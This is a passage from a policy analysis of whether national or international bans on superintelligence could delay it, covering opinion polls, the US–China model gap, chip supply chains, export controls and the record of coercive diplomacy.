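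The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, asked about it more directly that autumn in a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% combines two different groups, because people who would accept superintelligence once it is proved safe may expect that proof soon.

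In January 2025 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. Sixty per cent favoured a ban on developing AI models smarter than humans, and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Campaigners commissioned the two surveys closest to the question of a ban, and respondents to both answered without being told that China might carry on regardless. Support would probably be lower if the question included the likely losses in jobs, share prices and national standing.

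The American midterms provide newer but vaguer evidence. The Alliance for Secure AI says its own polling just before the election found that 81% of voters wanted candidates "who support AI safety", though very few candidates would say they oppose it. NBC News' exit poll found that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll combined the two topics, so a voter angry about an electricity bill or a noisy data centre nearby could give the same answer as one afraid of extinction.

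Public opinion is thus a weaker obstacle to a ban than the veto or the government whips, but it is largely untested. People often like a policy better when they have lost nothing by it, and a pause long enough to matter would hurt pension funds and employers as well as laboratories.

### How far behind the others are

If an American ban passed and companies obeyed it, development in the United States would stop. The effect on the rest of the world would depend first on how quickly developers elsewhere could reach the level at which the Americans had stopped.

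Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot". Epoch AI has tried to measure the lead with an index that puts the results of many tests on a single scale. It counts the months between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. In January 2026 it reported that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

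Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were closer still. In October 2025 Epoch AI put their average lag behind the best model of any kind at about three months. This gap is smaller than the Chinese one, even though Chinese firms now release many of the strongest open models, probably in part because the average includes a period when the American company Meta was releasing strong open models.

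These measurements could be wrong in either direction. Laboratories may keep their best systems private for months, and a company that does so is further ahead than its public scores indicate. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which would make a follower look closer than it is. But a lead in test scores may overstate the time a determined state would need to catch up if it gave one project most of the country's chips. A plausible range for China's lag is roughly four to eighteen months, with a middle estimate of about seven.

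An American law could stop Meta or anyone else from releasing new open-weight models, but it could not recall the weights that people abroad had already downloaded. Those people would start only a few months behind the frontier, though most would lack the chips to go much further.

### From a lead to a delay

The gap is not the same as the delay. Let D be the distance from the leader's present position to some milestone, such as ASI, counted in months of the leader's own progress. Without a ban, the leader gets there after D months. The follower is L months behind, so it has L + D months of the same progress to make. If it moves at r times the leader's pace, it needs (L + D)/r months. The delay is the difference between the two arrival times:

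delay = (L + D)/r − D

If the leader is two years from a milestone and the follower is six months behind, the follower needs 30 months to reach it at the leader's pace, a delay of six months (30 ÷ 1 − 24). At half that pace, the delay is 36 months (30 ÷ 0.5 − 24). The table gives the delay in months for a six-month gap and three distances to the milestone.

| Distance to the milestone (D) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
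|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 | 9 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 24 months | 36 | 13.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 60 months | 72 | 22.5 | 6 | −7.2 |

If the follower moves at the leader's pace, a ban delays ASI by the gap between them, however far off ASI is. If the follower is slower, an early ban gains more delay than a late one, because the follower falls further behind the leader's old schedule every month. If it is faster, an early ban gives it more time to make up the gap. The break-even pace, at which the ban gains no delay, is 1 + L/D times the leader's, where L is the gap and D is the time the leader would have needed to reach the milestone. For a six-month gap and a milestone two years away, that is 1.25 times the leader's pace.

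A negative figure in the table would mean that the ban had made ASI arrive earlier. This could happen only if the ban made the follower speed up. A follower that was already moving fast enough to win would have reached ASI on the same date without the ban.

The formula assumes that the ban lasts until the follower arrives. If Congress lifts it after a year, the American companies resume where they stopped and the delay can't be more than a year. Repeal would be tempting once the follower drew level. A follower six months behind would do so after six months at the leader's pace, or after a year at half that pace. American newspapers would then report each new Chinese record, and the sponsors would have to defend the law to voters who could see that their country had lost its lead.

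If the Americans were going to build the first ASI, a halt in China alone, or in any other country that is behind, would not delay it. A Chinese halt would only remove the competitor that American companies cite when they explain why they can't slow down.

### Would the follower slow down?

The value of a ban depends mostly on r, which nobody has measured for a follower without a leader. The gap between American and Chinese models has varied since 2023 without growing steadily, so the Chinese firms must have moved at roughly the American pace, with r close to 1. They had much less compute, so they could hardly have kept up by repeating every American experiment.

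Followers save work because they know which approaches succeeded, can read published research, and can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these firms and wants tighter export controls, so it has reasons to stress the copying, but few people in the industry doubt that distillation happens on a large scale.

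A ban would stop progress on the American models, but the follower could keep learning from the existing ones until it caught up. After that it would have to advance without a leader to learn from, so its pace could change. If the follower covers the six-month gap at the leader's old pace (6 ÷ 1) and the next two years of progress at half that pace (24 ÷ 0.5), it takes 54 months to get where the leader would have been in 24. That 30-month delay is shorter than the 36 months from the simpler calculation but still five times the original gap.

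There are also reasons to expect a faster follower. Researchers who lost their jobs in California might accept offers in Beijing, Paris or Abu Dhabi, and investors would look to invest elsewhere. Chinese officials might see a chance to take the lead in a technology their rival had abandoned. If AI systems do more of the research, progress could accelerate even without a leader to copy. An American government could keep r down by tightening chip export controls, and the Sanders–Casar bill points in that direction.

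An American ban may also change the motives of the Chinese companies that are now behind. Both sides hurry partly because they fear each other, so a Chinese company with no American competitor could spend longer on testing. But the ban would not stop Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot from competing with one another.

On balance, a moderate slowdown seems more likely than a speed-up, mainly because compute is short. If r fell to 0.8 for the whole distance, a seven-month gap and a two-year milestone would give a delay of nearly 15 months (31 ÷ 0.8 − 24). This estimate depends on guesses about both r and D, but it suggests roughly how long a delay a lone American ban would bring: more than a few weeks and probably less than three years, far short of the decades that a lasting halt might require.

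### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy, a G20 country, has already shut out a leading AI product by itself. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check its users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

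To study the block's effect on programmers, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, assuming that the output of both groups would otherwise have moved together. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

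A later version of their work, with more than 36,000 users, had more mixed results. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. So even the effect of losing ChatGPT on programmers' work is uncertain, at least for the ChatGPT of early 2023.

The clearer finding is that within days, many Italians were looking for a way to reach the service their regulator had blocked, and anyone with a few euros for a virtual private network (VPN) could find one. A single-country ban on using AI would therefore be very easy to evade. A ban on training would be harder to evade, because a VPN doesn't help a company move ten thousand chips out of the country, though the company can rent chips abroad. OpenAI also complied within a day or so, giving up a large market at the request of a medium-sized country,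 but it risked only a month of Italian subscriptions and a fine, and no one asked it to stop building models.

Several other authorities followed Italy by opening inquiries, and the European data protection board set up a task force, but no other country in the European Union blocked the service. The episode lasted four weeks and concerned privacy, so it can't show how governments would react if a country stopped AI development because it feared for everyone's lives. It also didn't test the delay formula, because development in San Francisco continued throughout.

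### Going first, or going together

The people who most want to stop superintelligence mostly agree that one country's ban is not enough. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, wants each country to prohibit it as a "key first step" to protect its own sovereignty, and then to work for an agreement that halts it everywhere. National bans alone would protect sovereignty only weakly. A British ban, for example, would not stop a superintelligence from being built in California or Hangzhou, and it would be just as dangerous to Britain as one built at home.

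The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draws the harsher conclusion. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in *Time* in 2023 that a moratorium on large training runs had to be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If ASI kills everyone regardless of who builds it, a country that stops alone only briefly delays its own destruction, because someone else will build it. MIRI has drafted an international agreement for that reason. The formula supports this argument as long as r is above zero, since every such follower eventually reaches ASI.

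The reply is that r might fall to zero, because the others might stop too. A government that believes ASI would escape control has a selfish reason not to build it, whatever its rivals do. It hesitates to stop because it thinks its restraint would be useless if someone else went ahead. An American halt would remove that excuse for China, whose decision would then be the one that mattered. Washington has often warned about AI while its companies kept developing it, and giving up the lead would also be much better evidence that it meant the warnings.

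But the same halt would also make winning the race more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing regards extinction as nine times as bad as winning is good. It should stop if it puts the chance of extinction above 10%, where the expected gain from winning (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss from extinction (0.1 × 9). If an American withdrawal doubles the value of winning, the threshold rises to about 18% (2 ÷ 11). The American example makes Beijing more likely to stop only if it raises Beijing's estimate of the danger by more than it raises this threshold. Trump has said publicly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a Chinese leader who believes him would welcome the withdrawal.

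Nuclear testing is a rare case in which one state tried the same unilateral halt twice. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. Ronald Reagan's government refused, partly because it wanted to test new weapons, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Gorbachev tried again in October 1991. France suspended its tests the following April, and that autumn Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests, which also stopped Britain because it tested in Nevada. China continued until 1996. The main difference the second time was that the Cold War had ended and the weapons had lost much of their use. This suggests that governments are most likely to follow another country's halt when they already have little to gain by continuing.

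The American law of 1992 banned nuclear tests after September 1996, but the ban would lapse if another country tested after that date. A ban on superintelligence could work the same way, or it could take effect only when China passed an equivalent law. Either version answers the objection Casar has faced, that a domestic pause hands the lead to others. It might also attract people like Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, who wants an agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards but has not asked for the United States to halt alone.

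A ban that takes effect only when China joins causes no delay until then, but it has a chance of producing a much longer delay than a ban that starts at once and lapses if China goes ahead. The second kind gives a certain but short delay, and its opponents need only one credible report of a secret Chinese project to end it. India and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 met the condition in the nuclear law for the United States to resume its own testing, but Bill Clinton's government chose not to. It could hold back because seismograph readings had shown what had happened and the tests had not given either country a lead over the United States. An American president with a disputed intelligence report about a Chinese model would not be sure what China had built or whether it had taken the lead.

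## Supply-chain data: denying others the chips

A government that has stopped its own AI companies will want those in other countries to slow down, and withholding chips is the most direct way to slow them from outside. Withholding chips lowers r, the follower's pace in the delay formula. The United States has kept advanced AI chips from China since October 2022, and China has held back minerals in return, so there is evidence of how well denial works. But both governments were seeking an advantage over the other, not trying to stop AI, and American companies kept building larger models throughout.

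### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a set of design files. Engineers at Nvidia or one of its competitors spend a year or longer producing them, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS. They design the circuits with specialised software and license some ready-made parts of the design. The British company Arm is the leading licensor of processor designs, though RISC-V, a free alternative, is growing.

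A factory, or fab, then prints the design on silicon wafers, layer by layer. For the finest layers it uses ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Their mirrors come from the German company Zeiss and their light source from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. Before each exposure, another machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Japanese firms such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu are important suppliers of photoresist, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes nearly all the coating machines that work with EUV.

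Fabrication takes about three months. In a step called advanced packaging, another plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. The finished chip goes into a server, which is installed in a data centre.

The shares in this table come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper that measures how concentrated each step is. Most are market figures for 2024 or 2025. The right-hand column adds the governments that could order the suppliers to stop.

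| Step | Leading suppliers | Who has legal power over them |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, 86% | United States |
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | Mainly the United States |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands; Germany for the mirrors; United States for the light source |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms, 90% | Japan for the two largest |
| Most advanced processors | Fabs in Taiwan, 92% | Taiwan; United States through its export rules |
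| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms, 100% | South Korea for two; United States for one |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | Taiwan; United States through its export rules |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | China |
| Gallium | China, 99% | China |

American export controls reach Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used American software or tools, as nearly every advanced fab does. In May 2020 it acted alone in using the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments to the company that September.

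Many inputs cost very little compared with the finished chip, so Akimitsu argues that a higher price for one hardly matters, but losing it could stop production. This gives some small suppliers a great deal of power, at least until their customers' stocks run out.

### Which G20 countries could stop production

The United States could do the most, and the fastest. If it ordered Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to stop buying AI chips from TSMC, the last chips already in production would leave the packaging plants within about half a year. Export law would not be enough, because it doesn't cover sales to American data centres. The president would need emergency powers or an act of Congress, perhaps to ban imports of the chips. The suppliers' losses would be large. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers spent about $53 billion on components in 2025. American losses would be larger still,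 because the designers sell the chips for far more than they cost to make.

South Korea could sharply cut the output of AI chips by withholding high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Akimitsu's concentration index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, is 4,174 for HBM, which fits shares of about 57%, 22% and 21%. SK Hynix, the largest firm, and Samsung are both Korean, so South Korea has nearly four-fifths of the market and the American company Micron has about a fifth. Once buyers had used up their stocks, Micron could supply only a fraction of present demand, and new memory plants take years to build. An HBM ban would have little effect on phones and cars, which rarely use it. But South Korea would lose one of its most profitable exports and antagonize the ally that protects it from North Korea.

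Japan could stop advanced fabs almost everywhere by withholding photoresist, which usually spoils within a year in storage. But ordinary chips need photoresist too, so a complete ban would also hurt Japan's own carmakers. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan took a much milder step and tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. Korean fabs kept running because Japan still granted licences and buyers found other sources. The South Korean government funded domestic substitutes, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. A full embargo would have hurt more, but customers started looking for replacements as soon as they saw the risk.

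Germany could block production of new EUV machines by withholding their mirrors. Fabs would keep using the machines they have, so the loss would not stop present output and would limit growth only after a year or two. Britain has even less power, since existing Arm licences and designs would survive an export ban. China could shut its own fabs and withhold minerals from foreign ones, but those use rare earths and gallium mainly in machinery and specialised components, and many hold stocks. It could also blockade Taiwan, which would be an act of war. The other thirteen G20 countries control nothing comparable.

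Several proposals for an international halt depend on the concentration of the chip supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that stopping production is feasible because there are so few fabs, packagers, memory makers and EUV suppliers. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), inspectors could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a fab had closed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to rebuild the supply chain.

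The United States could stop the supply of nearly all the world's new AI chips, but not Huawei's, because China already has part of a supply chain that an American order would not close. *How to Catch a GPU* also warns that closing fabs works less well as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous system falls, because less advanced chips are then enough.

### American controls on China

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips that it later described as "critical for military advantage". The first rules restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and sold it to China legally. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

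In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on computing power per unit of chip area, which covered the H800. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to prevent resale (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). In December 2024 it added HBM and more chip-making machines to the controls (Covington, *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing*, 2024). Restrictions on machines should matter for longer than restrictions on chips, because chips are useful for only a few years but a fab can keep producing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes this point about its own proposed treaty.

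The United States then loosened some of its export controls. On 8 December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a stronger chip than the H100, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews such sales case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). A government trying to halt Chinese AI would not have made that argument. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029.

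The controls have probably held back Chinese chip-making a great deal. China has never received an EUV machine, and Huawei still uses production processes several years behind TSMC's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte by 2028. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei will produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia (1 ÷ (11 × 9)). Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only 11%.

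Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

The effect on Chinese models is much harder to find, since their lag of about seven months hasn't grown steadily. Chinese companies might have taken the lead without the controls, but no one can observe that. They had bought many chips before the rules tightened, and they could smuggle or rent more and copy others' work. A shortage of compute might take years to show up in their models, or might never matter as much as the US government hoped.

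### Smuggling, substitution and rented chips

Smuggling has made up some of the shortage. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. That gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons. At $30,000 a chip, that gap would buy at most about 107,000 H100s, which is less than 1% of the world's AI compute but more than Horinger has.

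Chinese companies have also turned to domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for years, but will train on domestic ones at extra cost when they have to. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, but techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as untested.

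Beijing has encouraged the switch by telling its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to almost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). American controls and Chinese policy both contributed to that fall and gave Huawei customers it might not have won by competing.

Renting American chips was easier than smuggling them, because a Chinese company could use them in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything, and BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS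 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such companies. Operators that were already doing so before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the working speed used earlier for the Sanders–Casar bill, 750 chips would need nearly 13 months to reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. So the rule would allow small models and experiments but make it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips. A company might try to get around the rule by renting just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. To stop that, BIS would depend on foreign data centres to find out who owns their customers.

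The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Indonesia and Brazil are in the G20, as are China and Russia, which were already under stricter controls. A court may strike down the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

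The same rule formally repealed a control on exporting model weights, part of a Biden-era framework that BIS had never enforced. Renting American chips may now be harder for a Chinese company than it was in October, but a finished model can still be sent abroad as a file.

### Rare earths and retaliation

China responded mainly by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which analysts widely saw as retaliation for new chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it required licences to export seven rare earths. That October it announced far wider controls, which would also require licences for foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened tariffs of 100% and a ban on exports of critical software.

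The two governments made a deal within weeks, and China suspended the October controls in November 2025. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The gallium ban is also suspended, until 27 January, but VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that exporters still need licences and may not sell to the American military. China also promised general licences under the April 2025 controls, and the White House said this would remove those controls in practice. In November 2026 American officials were still complaining that Beijing had not fully kept its promises.

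In exchange for the suspension, China got a one-year pause in a new US rule, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. The rule, introduced in September 2025, had extended US export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Retaliation did not remove the older and more important chip controls, and Trump still refused to sell China Nvidia's newest chips.

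China cannot use its control of critical minerals as leverage often without weakening it. Akimitsu finds that China's share of most critical minerals is higher in refining than in mining or reserves, so other countries could reduce their dependence by building refineries. Every threat from Beijing gives them a reason to do so, but building them would take years, and a government that withheld chips next month would still depend on China.

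Smaller countries are more exposed than the United States. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on US chip companies* (Lowenkron, 2025) reports that the White House said China would let shipments resume as part of the autumn deal. On 19 November the Dutch suspended their order. The Netherlands has a monopoly on the most important machine in chip-making, yet pressure from a dispute over cheap chips made it largely back down within two months.

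South Korea or Japan would face still more pressure if it withheld supplies from everyone to halt AI, because both Washington and Beijing would object. The United States could put tariffs on the country's cars or question its own commitment to defend the country. China could cut off minerals and close its market. Both would also offer a lot of money to any company willing to replace the missing supplies. Some strategists therefore want several middle powers to act together.

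### Chips that are already installed

Even a state that withstood all this pressure could stop only the supply of new chips. By January 2026, companies worldwide had bought AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and those chips would keep working under an embargo.

How long the chips would last depends partly on how often they break. Over 54 days of training on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faults in the processors and 72 from faults in their memory, according to Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. That is 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. Technicians can repair or restart many faulty chips, so permanent losses should be lower. An anonymous compilation, *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, puts them at about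 4% a year.

Some investors say AI chips have a useful life of only two or three years, but they mean the time before a newer chip makes the old one unprofitable. Epoch AI similarly finds that, across five modern chip designs, the median time between a chip's release and the last leading model that developers trained on it was 3.9 years. During an embargo there would be no newer chips to buy, so owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running. According to the software engineer Goedecke, Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

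If a fraction f of the chips fails each year, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)ᵗ. The table applies this formula to both failure rates. The last row uses the deliberately harsh assumption that every chip stops working 3.9 years after purchase.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% fail each year | 96% | 88% | 82% |
| 9% fail each year | 91% | 75% | 62% |
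| Every chip stops after 3.9 years | 96% | 58% | 0% |

The 58% figure is high because most chips are new. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips bought in the eleven months before an embargo would make up more than half the stock, and they would still be running three years later.

At a 9% annual failure rate, about 9.4 million of 15 million H100s would still work after five years. If one developer could use all the working chips, they would perform about 10²⁸ operations a month, a thousand times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. The chips are divided among many owners, who use most of them to run existing models, but a government could requisition a large part. Better algorithms would make up for the failed chips if they cut the compute needed for a given result by 9% a year, and recent progress has been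 much faster.

An embargo would do much more to prevent growth in the world's stock of chips than to shrink it. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be nearly 16 times its present size after three years. With no new chips and 9% of existing ones failing each year, it would be three-quarters of its present size, or about 5% of what it would otherwise have been. If ASI needs ten times today's compute, an embargo might delay it for many years, until algorithms improved enough or someone rebuilt the supply chain, but it would hardly delay ASI if today's chips are enough. No one knows how much compute ASI needs, so a government would have to decide on an embargo despite that uncertainty.

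An embargo by any country other than the United States would also leave American companies ahead. The five that own most of the world's AI compute would keep it, while their rivals would lose the chance to catch up. If South Korea stopped exporting memory chips, the AI chips already in California and Texas would become more valuable, and South Korea would have no legal power to turn them off.

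## The record of threats and sanctions: coercive diplomacy

An embargo would leave millions of AI chips running, and only a government with legal power over their owners can order them switched off. Any other government has to ask, and it can threaten harm if refused. Backing a demand with a threat in this way is called coercive diplomacy, and it is meant to succeed without full-scale war. States have made hundreds of such demands over the past century, mostly about territory, troops, trade and each other's policies. None was a demand to stop developing AI, but political scientists have counted how often these demands worked.

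### Stopping a rival that has already started

In 1960, Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, distinguished threats meant to deter from threats meant to compel (Sechser 2011, *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*). Deterrence is meant to keep another state from starting something, while compellence is meant to make it stop or undo something it is already doing. Telling a rival to halt frontier AI is compellence, because its laboratories are already training models.

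Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. A state that deters can draw a line and wait for the other side to move first, while a state that compels has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. If it sets a deadline and doesn't act when the other side misses it, everyone can see that the threat was empty.

Obeying an ultimatum is more humiliating than being deterred. A government that has been deterred can say it never meant to attack, but one that closes its most famous companies after an ultimatum has submitted in public. It also has to give up something it already has. If Washington promised never to build large language models today, it would give up a whole industry, whereas in 2015 it would have given up very little.

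### What a demand needs

The target has to know what to stop and by when, or it can make a small concession and keep talking until the work is finished. It also has to believe the threat. The sender needs a way to check compliance to know when to withdraw the threat. The target also needs some assurance that obeying will end the matter, because it has no reason to obey if it expects to suffer either way.

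John F. Kennedy's demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in October 1962 met all these conditions fairly well. On 27 October his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States needed a commitment by the next day. The warships around Cuba and the troops gathering in Florida made the threat believable. American aircraft later photographed the missiles on the decks of departing ships. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey. Even so, he kept up the naval blockade until Nikita Khrushchev also agreed to withdraw Soviet bombers, the kind of further demand that targets of threats fear.

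A demand to stop superintelligence would be much weaker on most of these points. Without a test for superintelligence, "stop building it" doesn't specify what the target must stop doing. A compute limit would be clearer but wouldn't cover advances from better algorithms. Aerial photographs couldn't confirm that a model's weights had been deleted. And because the halt might have to last for decades, the country making the demand could never declare the matter closed.

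### Threats of force since 1918

Sechser built his dataset because research on coercion had paid far more attention to deterrence than to compellence. It covers just over 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. *Standoffs*, a chapter of his book with Matthew Fuhrmann on nuclear coercion, uses these cases to show that nuclear-armed states have no more success with such threats than other states, even when they have nuclear superiority over the target. In a 2013 article, Sechser and Fuhrmann put the success rates at about 20% for nuclear states and 32% for the rest. The difference doesn't prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, since nuclear states may make harder demands.

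Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat is more likely to work if the challenger could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. They can destroy a disputed province but not occupy it, and a state that used them over anything less than its own survival would face retaliation or isolation.

Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in the same year. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and counted each side's result separately, which gave him 52 observations. The side with more warheads got what it wanted 54% of the time, and the side with fewer about 15%. He argues that the state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run more risk of one. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that many of his crises contained no compellent threat, and that a state might count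 as successful merely for resisting such a threat. The sample is also small, and the same few rivals appear repeatedly.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, take a middle position. They find that nuclear compellence has succeeded 30% of the time. In their theory, being able to inflict much more nuclear damage than its opponent should help a state if the two sides had not already accounted for that advantage when they entered the crisis.

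If Kroenig is right, an American ultimatum to Beijing over AI would have a better chance of success than a Chinese one to Washington, because the United States has several times as many nuclear warheads as China. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, neither country's nuclear weapons would help it much. None of the three studies gives Xi Jinping much reason to expect that a nuclear threat would close OpenAI.

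*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* finds surprisingly weak evidence for the influential theory that democracies make more believable threats because voters punish leaders who back down. The datasets that earlier scholars used contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind, and did not properly measure whether threats worked. An American president who publicly promised to stop Chinese AI would probably need other ways to convince Beijing that the threat was serious.

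### Sanctions

Economic threats are easier to carry out than military ones, and therefore easier to believe. The best-known study of sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, covers 204 episodes between the First World War and 2000. They judged that 34% succeeded, meaning that the target at least partly did what the sender wanted and the sanctions contributed to that result. Sanctions aimed at modest changes worked about half the time, but those meant to weaken a rival's military or force some other major change of policy worked only about 30% of the time. Closing a country's leading AI companies would clearly be a major change.

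Even 34% may be too high. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the study and accepted only five. He argued that force had settled 18 of them, and that in others the target had never really conceded or the dispute was only about trade. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war, not just whether they contributed, as Hufbauer's group had asked. His test is more relevant to a government that hopes to stop AI without fighting.

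Two newer datasets are much larger. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions project (TIES) lists 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that the sender never carried out. The Global Sanctions Data Base began with 729 cases from 1950 to 2016, and its success ratings rely largely on official government statements. Officials like to say their policies have worked, so these success rates warrant some caution.

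Hufbauer and his colleagues found that friends and close trading partners yield to sanctions more often than enemies do, since they have more to lose and less reason to fear that the sanctioning country will use the concession against them. American sanctions might therefore stop a laboratory in Britain or South Korea fairly quickly. China has more trade to lose than most countries but also more reason to expect Washington to exploit any concession. China's own rare-earth controls got it only a pause in one American export rule, a much smaller concession than an end to frontier AI.

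### The cases that never reach a dataset

Selection effects distort all these success rates, because states choose when to threaten and when to provoke a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments are considering projects that a superpower dislikes. Fifty drop the idea because they expect trouble. The superpower threatens 30 of the others, and nine of those give in. It doesn't threaten the last 20 because it thinks threats would be useless.

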